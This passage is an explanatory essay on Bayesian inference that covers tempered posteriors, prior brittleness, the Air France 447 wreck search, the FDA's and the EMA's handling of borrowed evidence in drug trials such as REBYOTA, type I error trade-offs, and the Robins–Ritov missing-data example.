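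One remedy is to trust the likelihood less. A tempered posterior raises it to a power η, usually below 1, before combining it with the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}\; p(\theta)$$

Counting the 20 patients from four clinics as 11 independent ones was a simple case of tempering, with η set to 11/20, or 0.55. *priorsense* applies the same operation to the likelihood, but here the analyst keeps the altered posterior as the answer.

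In 2017 Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated regression data in which about half of the points had no noise and the rest were noisy, but the model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. Although the model included the correct regression line, the standard posterior favoured needlessly complicated curves that predicted poorly. Raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 fixed most of the problem. They chose η by testing how well each value predicted every observation from the ones before it.

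Tempering makes the posterior wider and gives the prior more influence, which helps if the data contain less information than the likelihood implies. But it does not change which parameter values the posterior approaches as data accumulate, and a tempered normal model still has thin tails.

### Models that nearly agree but give opposite answers

A likelihood is never exactly right, so analysts assume that a nearly right model gives nearly right answers. Owhadi and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail completely. However many data points there are, a model arbitrarily close to the analyst's can give almost any answer if the measurements are precise enough. They measured closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

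Their simplest example estimates the mean of a distribution on a scale from 0 to 1 from a single observation, 0.5. One model gives a posterior estimate of about 0.5. A second model is identical except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where it makes observations almost impossible unless the mean is very close to 1. Because the observation fell in that interval, the second model's estimate is close to 1. The interval is so narrow that hardly any other data could distinguish the two models.

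Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the brittleness proof but dispute its relevance. They take four data points between 0.15 and 0.40, for which an ordinary model gives a posterior mean of 0.26. By putting gaps in the model at those four points, they can push the posterior mean close to 1, even though an ordinary model with a mean of 0.99 would give four values that low a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. Nobody could have known where to put the gaps before seeing the data, and the resulting model would not be believable afterwards. Wallstrom and Higdon conclude that too many absurd models count as close under total variation.

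Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out ever searching a set of priors for the worst one. They also argue that learning from data makes this instability unavoidable, because a model can learn only if some values of the unknown make the data more probable than others do. At the end of 2013, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that the challenges to Bayesian methods "remain unanswered in my opinion".

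Suppose the analyst uses a mixture prior and gives its vague part a weight of only 1%. This prior is within 0.01 of the purely informative one in total variation. Yet if the new estimate is −0.25, the posterior mean is 0.27 with the informative prior and −0.20 with the mixture. The two priors are nearly identical but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the treatment helps or harms, and most people would prefer the mixture's answer. This sensitivity to the prior is useful here because it allows strong evidence to overrule the prior.

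Total variation hides this difference because it ignores ratios between small probabilities. At −0.25 the mixture has more than a billion times the density of the informative prior. If two priors never differ by more than 10% in density at any value, the odds of any conclusion can differ by at most 21%, so a 95% probability can fall only to about 94%. This kind of closeness is far more useful for priors, but it is less reassuring for likelihoods, where the differences multiply with each observation. In one of Owhadi and colleagues' examples, the worst-case probability that a measurement exceeds a threshold is 0.50 before any data. If the probability of each data point is uncertain by 10%, the worst case rises to 0.98 after 20 points.

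That figure assumes that all 20 errors favour the same conclusion, which is unlikely if they are unrelated but quite possible if they have a common cause, such as a faulty instrument or patients who influence one another. An analyst can't guard against every model that is mathematically close, so it is more useful to ask the people who know how the data were collected what the common cause might be, write a likelihood that allows for it, and see whether the decision changes.

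## Where has an informative prior paid off, and what did reviewers ask of it?

The clearest success for an informative prior is a search at sea, because the searchers eventually found the wreck and could see which of their assumptions had been right. Drug regulators seldom get such a clear answer and must judge a prior before they know whether it is accurate, so they ask many questions about where it came from.

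### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators knew where it had been about four minutes before its last automatic message, and calculated that it had come down within 40 nautical miles of that point, an area of about 17,000 square kilometres of deep ocean. After searches in 2009 and 2010 failed, the French accident investigators asked Metron, an American consulting firm, to map where the wreck probably lay.

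Lawrence Stone and colleagues at Metron built the prior as a mixture, with a 35% weight on a uniform distribution over the whole circle. Another 35% went to a distribution based on nine earlier accidents in which airliners lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The remaining 30% went to calculations that traced the drift of recovered bodies back towards the crash site.

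They then updated the map for the searches that had found nothing. Suppose cell i of the map has probability pᵢ, and a search would find the wreck with probability dᵢ if it lay there. After a failed search, the cell's probability becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i(1-d_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-d_j)}$$

The result depended heavily on an unsuccessful search in the first weeks, when ships towing microphones listened for the beacons on the two flight recorders. Each beacon should have sent out sound pulses for at least 30 days. Stone and colleagues assumed that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The beacons sat close together in the plane and could easily have failed together, so the team settled on an overall detection probability of 0.77.

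If the zone the ships covered had started with half of the total probability, the silence would have cut its share to 19%. But if both beacons had failed, the silence would have carried no information and the share would have stayed at 50%. By the team's own figures, if the plane was in that zone, there was about a 70% chance that both beacons had failed.

Stone and colleagues therefore also drew the map assuming that neither beacon had worked. That map put the highest probability close to the last known position, in an area that earlier planners had treated as largely searched. Searchers went there in 2011 and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

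The prior was partly responsible for the success. A uniform distribution over the circle puts less than 3% of its probability within 6.5 nautical miles of the centre, and the records of earlier crashes raised that considerably. But searchers had stayed away because of an assumption in the likelihood, the probability of detecting no beacon signal if the wreck was nearby. The failure of both beacons made that probability wrong for the whole zone at once.

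### REBYOTA

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have disturbed the gut's normal microbes, and the infection tends to come back. A health worker gives REBYOTA, an enema of gut microbes from screened donors' stool, to prevent another recurrence.

Rebiotix, the maker of RBX2660, originally planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials. But unapproved stool transplants were already widely available, and few patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FDA acknowledged the problem and recommended that the company consider innovative designs, such as formally borrowing earlier data. The company ran one phase 3 trial and analysed it with a hierarchical model that also used data from its phase 2 trial.

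The phase 2 evidence was promising but weak. The trial randomised 133 patients to two doses, one dose or placebo. In the main comparison, 56% of patients given two doses stayed free of recurrence, against 43% on placebo, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). One dose did about as well as two, so the company took one dose into phase 3 and borrowed data from the phase 2 one-dose and placebo groups.

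The Phase 3 trial randomised 289 patients 2:1 to REBYOTA or placebo, and the primary analysis included 262. The table shows the share with no recurrence within eight weeks. The probabilities in the first three rows use flat priors on the two rates, and the last row shows results from the company's model.

| Data | REBYOTA | Placebo | Difference | Probability that REBYOTA is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
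| Phase 2, one dose | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 20 points | 97% |
| Phase 3 alone | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) | 9 points | 92% |
| Both trials added together | 151 of 216 (70%) | 72 of 128 (56%) | 14 points | 99.4% |
| Phase 3, borrowing from phase 2 | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points | 99.1% |

According to the FDA's briefing document for its advisers (FDA, 2022), the company and the agency had agreed on two thresholds. A probability above 0.9993 would have counted as a substitute for two successful trials, and one above 0.975 as a single successful trial. The result passed only the lower threshold, and would have missed both without the phase 2 data. With the same success rates, a trial that didn't borrow the phase 2 data would have needed about 500 patients to reach 0.975.

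The two trials had defined their analysis populations differently, so the FDA's main request was that Rebiotix apply the phase 3 definitions to the borrowed phase 2 data. It also asked for matching definitions of success and follow-up periods. Rebiotix answered that the definitions of success were equivalent and that no treatment had failed in the extra week of phase 2 follow-up. Realigning the populations raised the probability of superiority from 0.986 to 0.991. Rebiotix also found that its planned analysis had used a preliminary phase 2 dataset that wrongly left out six patients, but correcting this did not change the conclusion.

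The model nearly pooled the two trials, although their placebo groups had quite different results (44% and 62%, with a conflict P value of about 0.05). Borrowing lowered the phase 3 placebo estimate by almost 5 points and the REBYOTA estimate by less than 1, so nearly all of the gain in estimated benefit came from the lower placebo estimate.

There were reasons to expect the placebo groups to differ. Most phase 2 patients must have had at least two recurrences to qualify, while about a third of phase 3 patients had had only one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that these patients were less likely to relapse. They also suspect that the sensitive laboratory test most sites used let in some people without the infection. The phase 3 data give mixed support to the first explanation. Placebo patients with more than three earlier episodes did worse than the rest (54% against 67% success), but those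 with three or more did slightly better than those with fewer (64% against 61%).

If the phase 2 patients were sicker, the model pulled the phase 3 placebo rate towards a value that did not apply, and 13 points may overstate the benefit for phase 3 patients. Chance could easily explain the difference between the treatment effects of 20 and 9 points.

*Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wang, 2022) records that on 30 November 2022 the review committee recommended approving REBYOTA. The FDA approved it that year. The prior helped patients get a treatment based on a trial that could realistically recruit. It is less clear whether the prior also made the estimate more accurate.

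### Adult evidence in children with diabetes

Empagliflozin and linagliptin lower blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes. When their maker sought approval for children, it used the predictive models described earlier. The FDA's reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children but judged the adult data relevant because the underlying mechanism is similar.

The analyses that borrowed from adults were supportive, accompanying the ordinary comparison with placebo in DINAMO, a trial that randomised 158 patients aged 10 to 17. The trial measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. After 26 weeks, empagliflozin had lowered HbA1c by 0.84 percentage points more than placebo (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.50). For linagliptin the difference was 0.34 points, with an interval from a 0.99-point reduction to a 0.30-point increase. In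 2023 the FDA approved empagliflozin for children aged 10 and over, but it did not approve linagliptin for children.

The linagliptin result is more instructive because a strong prior could have changed the answer. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that adult trials showed a reduction of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.1. The table shows how the children's result would change with this evidence at different strengths.

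| Prior for the effect in children | Information, relative to the children's trial | Posterior reduction in HbA1c | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0.34 | 85% |
| Centred on 0.6, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.4 times | 0.42 | 94% |
| Centred on 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 (adult data in full) | 11 times | 0.58 | Over 99.9% |

If the adult data were used at full weight, the children's results would hardly matter. Even if linagliptin had raised HbA1c by 0.5 points in the trial, the posterior would show a reduction of 0.5 and a probability of benefit above 99.9%. The FDA warns that undiscounted adult data can overwhelm a paediatric trial in this way. With the trial's actual result, the probability would have reached 97.5% only if the adult evidence had counted for nearly as many children as the trial enrolled in the two groups it compared. Reviewers can debate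 whether that weight is reasonable more easily when it is expressed as a number of children than as a standard deviation.

Neither decision needed the prior, since empagliflozin succeeded without it and linagliptin failed even with the adult evidence. These cases therefore suggest that the FDA will consider borrowing from adult data, but they are weaker evidence that borrowing improves its decisions.

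### The FDA's rule for success

In its draft guidance of January 2026, the FDA cites both REBYOTA and the diabetes drugs as examples. It expects a Bayesian trial to state a rule for success in advance, usually of the form

$$\Pr(d > a) > c$$

d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the company must reach. For REBYOTA, a was zero and the lower value of c was 0.975. The value of a can matter as much as the prior. If the FDA had required a benefit of at least 5 percentage points, the probability would have been about 93%, and REBYOTA would have fallen short of 0.975.

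The FDA describes three ways to choose the thresholds. The first is to calibrate them to the type I error rate. The company sets a to zero (or to the agreed margin, in a trial meant to show that a drug is not much worse than another) and then finds the value of c that keeps the error rate at 2.5%, simulating trials if the design is complicated.

The second approach is to read the posterior probability directly. If the probability that the drug works is 0.98, the probability that it doesn't is 0.02, and the question is whether a 2% risk is acceptable for this disease. Here the FDA asks for a prior that summarises the outside evidence accurately and completely. Such a trial also needs different performance measures. Bayesian power is the trial's chance of success averaged over a prior for the effect, rather than calculated at one assumed effect. The probability of a correct decision is the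 share of successful trials in which the drug worked.

The third way weighs benefits against risks. In the simplest version, the company raises a until the benefit would outweigh the drug's known harms. A fuller version assigns a loss to each kind of wrong decision and chooses the rule with the smallest expected loss. By the reasoning used earlier for a threshold of 0.95, a threshold of 0.975 makes sense if approving a useless product is 39 times as bad as rejecting a good one, and 0.9993 if it is about 1,500 times as bad. The FDA does not offer such ratios and gives this approach only a few sentences.

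### What the FDA asks about borrowed evidence

A company that wants to borrow outside evidence must first explain why it can't run a larger trial. The FDA names children's medicine and rare diseases as the usual areas for borrowing, and will consider others case by case. The company then has to show that the evidence is relevant and reliable.

The relevance of earlier data depends on whether the patients, treatments and outcome measures match those in the new trial, and whether the trials handled events such as patients stopping treatment the same way. The FDA prefers data on individual patients because summaries hide differences that an analyst could adjust for. For a proposed trial in children with multiple sclerosis, for example, statisticians modelled how the relapse rate changes with age to make the adult data more relevant. Trials that companies designed for regulators are usually reliable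 enough, but medical records and other sources may need more checking.

The FDA also considers it safer to borrow a randomised comparison than the results of a single group. In the REBYOTA trials, for example, the placebo rates differed by 18 points, so borrowing only the old placebo group would have shifted the estimated benefit by the full difference.

Besides fixing its inclusion rules in advance, the company has to consider evidence against the drug as well as for it. Selection bias is still hard to eliminate, because companies normally start phase 3 only after an encouraging phase 2, and encouraging results tend to be partly luck. The FDA also warns that reanalysing old trials to match a new one can build lucky results into the prior. The REBYOTA realignment carried some of this risk, though the FDA asked for it and the conclusion was the same without it.

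The company must also state how much weight the prior carries. The FDA suggests reporting the prior's effective sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes, along with its ratio to the size of the new trial. The effective sample size must be counted in patients from the target population. For example, if children's outcomes have twice the variance of adults', 100 adults carry as much information as 200 children. If the prior's weight depends on how well it agrees with the trial data, the company must recalculate the effective sample size after the trial. For REBYOTA, borrowing from groups totaling 82 patients narrowed the interval around the difference about as much as adding 70 patients would have.

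The simulations of prior-data conflict described earlier should include the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. The company should also compare its design with simpler ones, which can show whether the borrowing was worthwhile. It must supply the code and enough detail to reproduce the results. Anyone planning a formal elicitation to decide how much to borrow should consult the agency first.

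### Europe and the international rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at a much earlier stage. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) mostly lists questions that the reflection paper should answer. It starts from the position that non-Bayesian methods have been the standard, and from a 1998 international guideline that allows Bayesian ones "when the reasons for their use are clear" and the conclusions are robust enough. The first question is when a company has to justify using Bayesian methods, and what the justification should cover.

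The FDA has at least partly answered several of the other questions, such as how to define success and which error measures could replace the type I error rate when a prior borrows outside data. Others on the EMA's list go further, covering tipping-point analyses and the possibility that several analyses could use the same prior information. For example, a meta-analysis that pooled REBYOTA's phase 2 result with the phase 3 result that borrowed from it would count the phase 2 patients twice.

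The EMA took comments on the concept paper until 30 April 2026. Its timetable is to draft the reflection paper between July 2026 and June 2027, publish the draft in September 2027, and publish the final version in June 2028. The FDA's document is also a draft, labeled "Not for implementation" on the agency's web page, and it binds neither the agency nor companies.

A third document, ICH E20, covers adaptive trials, whose design can change during the trial according to rules fixed in advance. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. According to the EMA's paper, in 2025 it reached step 2b, the stage at which regulators endorse a draft for public comment.

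Drug companies have a practical interest in common rules, since one trial often has to satisfy several regulators. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the trade group PhRMA praised the FDA's draft but asked the agency to work towards harmonised guidelines through the council and to reduce the documentation burden. The RWE Collaborative (2026) at Duke University says in a comment letter that China's regulator released its own guidance on Bayesian methods shortly after the FDA did. It also asks the FDA for examples of where the agency would like to see Bayesian methods in future.

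### Two objections to the FDA's approach

The statistician Frank Harrell, who has worked for the FDA for eight of the past ten years, welcomes the draft. In *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), he says its main attraction is that the agency accepts purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance for the first time. But he has long objected to calibrating Bayesian decisions to the type I error rate, because that rate does not measure how likely the drug is to work. Ji summarises this argument.

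The two approaches conflict most when analysts look at the data repeatedly. With a flat prior, a 97.5% threshold and five evenly spaced looks, a useless drug has about a 7% chance of passing at least once, so a calibrated design needs a higher threshold. For a Bayesian who trusts the prior, a posterior probability of 98% means the same after one look or five. In *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Harrell argues that the usual non-Bayesian stopping rules are so conservative that trials stop "way, way too late". A regulator who doubts the prior may still want a guarantee that doesn't depend on it.

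In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, Gelman (2026) is less concerned about calibration when the prior carries no information, because the Bayesian and non-Bayesian analyses are then nearly the same. With an informative prior, Gelman shares the FDA's reservations about the type I error rate. Witold Więcek, who works with Gelman, was disappointed that the draft put calibration first. Więcek liked the section on weighing losses but doubted that anyone could design a trial from one paragraph.

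REBYOTA's thresholds mixed the two approaches. The company chose 0.975 because it corresponds to a 2.5% false-positive rate without borrowing, but applied it to an analysis that did borrow. If the analysts had averaged the two trials' effects according to their precision, a difference of 7.5 points in phase 3 would have been enough to pass, and a product with no effect would have reached that difference about 12% of the time. The real model could borrow less when the trials disagreed, so its false-positive rate would have been different. Still, the 0.975 threshold did not provide the usual protection against false positives.

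The other objection is that people blame Bayesian methods for FDA rejections when the agency often didn't trust the earlier data. A commenter on Więcek's post who uses Bayesian methods by default wrote that the FDA has lately worried more about the data companies want to borrow than about how they borrow it. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the REBYOTA review fits it, since the FDA accepted the hierarchical model and questioned which phase 2 patients belonged in it.

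Trial statisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and colleagues list three dangers of Bayesian methods in a *JAMA* comment that Gelman discusses: losing some of the benefits of randomisation, letting companies bring in their own priors, and relying on assumptions that nobody can verify. Gelman rejects the first, because a Bayesian analysis of a randomised trial still uses the randomised comparison. He is right when the prior is on the treatment effect. But when a model also borrows outside results for each group separately, Evans and colleagues have a point, because outside patients can shift the placebo estimate, as they did by almost 5 points for REBYOTA.

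On the second danger, one of Gelman's readers asked why a regulator would let a drug company choose the prior at all, given its interest in the outcome. Gelman replied that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to set how many patients they recruit, and have to justify those choices too. Gelman does agree with Evans and colleagues on a safeguard, which is to report the result from a noninformative prior or a non-Bayesian method next to the result from the prior that borrows. For REBYOTA, that would have meant reporting 92% alongside 99.1%.

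## When does a prior add nothing over a standard test or estimator?

Borrowing old data made REBYOTA's result more convincing, but it also raised the chance that a useless product would pass. For the most common kinds of test, no method can add power by borrowing without also adding false positives. This includes adaptive methods, which use old data when they agree with the new data and discount them when they don't. A similar problem arises in estimation, where a formula with no prior can get the right answer from data that mislead many Bayesian analyses.

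### Borrowing as a lower pass mark

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove the result for any trial that has a uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same limit on type I error has more power, whatever the true effect. Such tests exist for one-sided questions about a response rate, an event count or a normal mean with known variance, and for comparing two normal means. For comparing two response rates, the best available test is the most powerful only among tests that pass a working drug more often than a useless one. Few people would want a test without that property, so the conclusion is much the same.

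Their example is a cancer drug for a tumour type so rare in children that a separate children's trial isn't worthwhile, so the investigators add a group of 40 children to an adult trial. A response rate of 20% would be uninteresting, so the drug should pass only if the children's true response rate is higher. With a 5% limit on type I error, the standard test passes the drug if at least 13 children respond. This gives an actual error rate of 4.3%, and lowering the pass mark to 12 would raise it to 8.8%, above the limit.

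Twelve responders are about 3 times as likely if the true rate is 30% as if it is 20%, 13 are about 5 times as likely, and 16 are about 27 times as likely. The ratio rises with every extra responder, and the same holds for any other true rate above 20%. A test that allows only a few false positives therefore has the most power when it passes only the highest counts, as this one does.

Suppose that 12 of 40 adults have responded to the same drug, a rate of 30%. The adult trial is over, so its result is a fixed number, like the 20% in the hypothesis. Before treating any children, an analyst can run any borrowing method on every possible result from 0 to 40 responders and list the ones that would pass. That list is a test based on the children's data alone. If its error rate is at most 5%, it can't have more power than the best test with that limit. The same is true of adaptive methods, because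 the discount they apply is just another step in working out the list.

The table shows the results of a rule that passes the drug if the posterior probability of a rate above 20% exceeds 0.95. The last column gives a stricter threshold that brings the pass mark back to 13.

| Use of the adult data | Responders needed among 40 children | Type I error rate | Power if the true rate is 30% | Threshold that restores 13 |
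|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% | 0.95 |
| Power prior, adults at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 0.97 |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 0.97 |
| Robust mixture, starting weight 0.5 | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Power prior, weight estimated from the data | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 0.99 |

(The paper's text gives 12 for the mixture, but its own table has a posterior probability of 0.957 at 11 responders.)

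The methods differ only in how far they lower the threshold for success. Once the company tightens that threshold to control the error rate, they all become the standard test, and the adult data no longer affect the decision.

An adaptive method can do worse than the standard test. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues construct a deliberately extreme example that borrows from 100 adults with a 30% response rate only if the children's rate is exactly the same, meaning 12 responders. Keeping its error rate below 5% requires a threshold of 0.9976, and the drug then passes with 12 responders or with 16 or more, but fails with 13, 14 or 15. If the children's true rate is 30%, the method's power is 25%, compared with 42% for the standard test.

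The robust mixture prior in the earlier treatment example also gains its power by lowering the passing threshold for the estimate from 0.29 to about 0.17. An ordinary test with the same 13% type I error rate would be just as powerful.

### Are the old data really fixed?

The proof treats the adult result as given. Someone planning both trials together could instead pool all 80 patients and pass the drug if at least 23 respond. If adults and children share one true response rate, this rule has a type I error rate of about 4% and, at a true rate of 30%, power of about 64%, compared with 42% from the children alone.

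Once 12 adults have responded, however, the same rule needs responses from only 11 children, and its error rate is 16.1%. Both error rates are correct, but the 4% is an average that includes adult trials that went badly, after which the rule would have required more children to respond. In practice nobody borrows from a failed adult trial, so those cases would never reach a regulator, which seems a good reason to use the higher figure.

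The gain from pooling also depends on the two groups sharing one rate. If the adults' rate has no connection with the children's, chance variation in the adult result only shifts the pass mark at random, which reduces power. Kopp-Schneider (2024), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, proves that in single-group trials with a fixed amount of borrowing, treating the external data as random reduces power compared with a test that doesn't borrow but has the same type I error rate.

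### Is strict error control the right demand?

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that a trial can't borrow outside data and also strictly control type I error, and that the requirement for strict control should be relaxed when the outside data are relevant. Regulators have sometimes accepted this. The FDA, for example, allowed historical controls in trials of epilepsy drugs meant to be taken alone, although the type I error rate of such a trial can in principle reach 100%.

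In a single-group trial in children, a regulator who accepts a method that borrows adult data and has an 8.8% false-positive rate could get exactly the same decisions from a standard test with its false-positive limit set at 8.8%. The prior adds nothing to the test, but it can give a reason for choosing that limit. If the drug works in adults, it probably works in children too, so a false positive is less likely and missing a good drug is the bigger worry. Stating the limit openly may make it easier for reviewers to judge whether the adult evidence justifies it.

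Borrowing only for the placebo group is different, because the error rate then depends on how well the new placebo patients match the old ones. If the new patients do better, borrowing makes the drug look better than it is, as it may have done for REBYOTA. As this gap grows, the error rate of a method that never discounts the old data approaches 100%. If the new patients do worse, the error rate and the power both fall. *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions* (Kopp-Schneider, 2025) describes a "sweet spot" between these extremes, where borrowing raises power without raising the error rate.

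Nobody knows in advance whether external data will match a trial closely enough for borrowing to help, so Kopp-Schneider compares methods at their worst-case false-positive rates. In one example, a trial without borrowing has a 2.5% false-positive rate and 78% power. An adaptive borrowing method has a false-positive rate of up to 4.7%, depending on how much the external data differ from the trial's. An ordinary test run at 4.7% has 86% power, typically slightly more than the adaptive method.

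Kert Viele argues in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* (2026) that the worst case is the wrong thing to control. Viele, who works at Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, compares choosing an analysis to choosing an operation for patients who belong to one of two subtypes that no test can tell apart. The first operation kills 2.5% of patients in both subtypes. The second kills 1.0% in the first subtype and 2.6% in the second. A surgeon with a strict 2.5% limit for every subtype would have to reject the second operation, even though it would save lives overall if fewer than about 94% of patients belonged to the second subtype. A third operation, with death rates of 0.5% and 4.0%, has a lower overall death rate than the first if fewer than 57% of patients belong to the second subtype.

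If the death rates stand for type I error rates, and the subtypes for trials whose placebo patients do or don't match the old ones, borrowing becomes a way to reduce false positives. But just as the surgeon has to estimate how common each subtype is, the regulator has to estimate how often old placebo groups match new ones. The regulator's estimate is itself a prior, which a strict limit on the error rate was supposed to make unnecessary. Viele considers this judgement uncomfortable but unavoidable.

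### Putting a cap on the error rate

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs*, offer a compromise that caps the inflation in advance and ties it to the mismatch in the data. Their method starts from the Bayesian analysis with the old placebo data at full weight. Given the new placebo group's average, it finds the significance level κ at which an ordinary test would make the same decision as the Bayesian one. It then keeps that level within limits that the company and regulator have agreed, such as 1% and 7.5%:

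$$\kappa_{\text{capped}} = \max\{\min(\kappa,\ 0.075),\ 0.01\}$$

In a trial with 20 patients in each group and old data from 10 placebo patients, κ is about 3.7% if the new placebo average matches the old one exactly, which is slightly more lenient than the ordinary 2.5% test. If the new average is better by half a standard deviation of the patients' scores, κ would be about 10% but is capped at 7.5%. A second version also returns gradually to the ordinary test as the mismatch grows, reaching it when the gap is four standard errors. This avoids a weakness of the usual robust mixture, whose error rate rises again when the mismatch is very large.

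When the old data are accurate, the capped method has 94.3% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary test, and a lower type I error rate (1.8% against 2.5%). But its type I error rate can rise to 7.5% if the old data are inaccurate. An ordinary test run at 7.5% would have almost 96% power, so the capped method doesn't beat the best test with the same worst-case type I error rate.

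If the prior describes how placebo rates really vary, the method's error rate averages 2.4% and its power 92.7%, compared with 2.5% and 88.4% for the ordinary test. A company whose prior is right on average therefore gains power. Calderazzo and colleagues want the error limits to reflect how much the reviewers trust the old data, and a regulator who has little trust in that data can set the upper limit close to 2.5%.

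### Outcomes missing with known probabilities

In testing, a Bayesian method and a standard one can be tuned to agree. But in an example that James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997, a Bayesian analysis can go wrong however much data there is, because it leaves out something the investigators know for certain. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simplified version.

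Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients have a disease that only an expensive scan can detect. It has detailed records on 1,000 patients but can't afford to scan them all, so a computer decides at random, separately for each patient, whether to do a scan. A patient with record x gets a scan with probability π(x), which the computer calculates from a formula that the hospital wrote. The record could contain 100,000 items, so no two patients are alike. Let R be 1 if the patient has a scan and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let θ(x) be the probability of disease for someone with record x. The hospital wants to know ψ, the average of θ(x) over all patients.

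Suppose the formula gives half of the patients an 80% chance of a scan and the other half a 20% chance. The disease affects 60% of the first half and 20% of the second, so ψ is 40%. On average, the hospital scans 400 patients from the first half, of whom 240 have the disease, and 100 from the second half, of whom 20 do. So 260 of the 500 scanned patients, or 52%, have the disease. This is higher than ψ because the hospital scans more of the patients who are likely to be ill.

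The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after a 1952 paper by two survey statisticians, corrects this by weighting each outcome by the inverse of its known probability of being observed:

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

The hospital scans one in five patients in the second half, so each scanned patient there counts as five people. It scans 80% of the first half, so each scanned patient there counts as 1.25. The estimate is (240/0.8 + 20/0.2)/1,000 = 0.40, which is correct.

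The estimator needs no model of who gets the disease. It is right on average whatever θ(x) looks like, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as long as no scan probability is close to zero. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. If every scan probability is at least δ, then the estimate plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n\delta^2}}$$

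contains ψ with probability at least 1 − α. The price of covering every possible θ(x) is a wide interval. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.2, the 95% interval is plus or minus 21 percentage points, while the ordinary large-sample interval would be about plus or minus 5.

### Why the Bayesian answer can miss

The Bayesian starts from the likelihood. One patient contributes

$$\pi(x)^{R}\,(1-\pi(x))^{1-R}\;\times\;\theta(x)^{YR}\,(1-\theta(x))^{(1-Y)R}$$

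The part of the likelihood that contains π(x) doesn't involve θ(x), so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. The posterior for the disease rates is then the same whatever scan probabilities the hospital used, unless the prior for θ depends on π.

Giving each kind of patient a separate flat prior does no harm if there are only a few kinds, since the data soon show the rate for each. With 100,000 items in each record, practically every kind of patient is missing from the data, so the estimates for those patients depend on the prior. Suppose there are a million possible records, each with a separate flat prior on its disease rate. The 500 scans update 500 of those rates, and the other 999,500 keep their prior mean of 50%. The posterior for the overall rate is 50%, with a 95% credible interval of 49.9% to 50.1%. The interval is this narrow because a million independent flat priors together imply near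 certainty that the average rate is 50%, even though each prior is vague by itself.

A more sensible analyst would treat the records as exchangeable, with an unknown average rate that the data can estimate. The estimate is then 52%, with an interval of about 48% to 56%, which still excludes the true 40%. The exchangeability assumption is false here because a patient's chance of being scanned gives information about whether they have the disease. This kind of prior would work well if every patient had the same chance of a scan.

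More data don't help, because the interval in the exchangeable analysis narrows around 52%. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator can be uniformly consistent unless it uses π. Uniform consistency means that some sample size guarantees a small error whatever the disease rates are. Without it, an analyst can't know whether 1,000 patients, or a million, are enough. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how this conflicts with the likelihood principle, the rule that inferences should depend on the data only through the likelihood. Any method that follows this rule must give the same answer whether or not the analyst knows π, so it can't use π.

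### Bayesian answers

The economist Christopher Sims replied that the scans leave the posterior for unseen patients unchanged only because the prior doesn't assume that similar patients have similar risks. With a prior that made θ(x) smooth, each scan would also update the estimated rates of other patients. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works when a record has few items. With 100,000 items, hardly any two patients are close, so the prior would have to make the disease rate almost constant to link them, which introduces a large bias.

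Sims also proposed replacing the data with the weighted outcomes Z = RY/π(X) and fitting a Bayesian model to them. The posterior then closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw the original data away.

The most natural fix is a prior that lets the disease rate depend on the scan probability. In the hospital example, this only means estimating one rate for patients with an 80% chance of a scan and another for those with a 20% chance. Flat priors on the two rates give posterior means of 60.0% and 20.6%, and because the two groups are equally large, the overall estimate is 40.3%. According to *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post that takes the Bayesian side, the prior must allow this dependence, because otherwise no Bayesian estimator is uniformly consistent.

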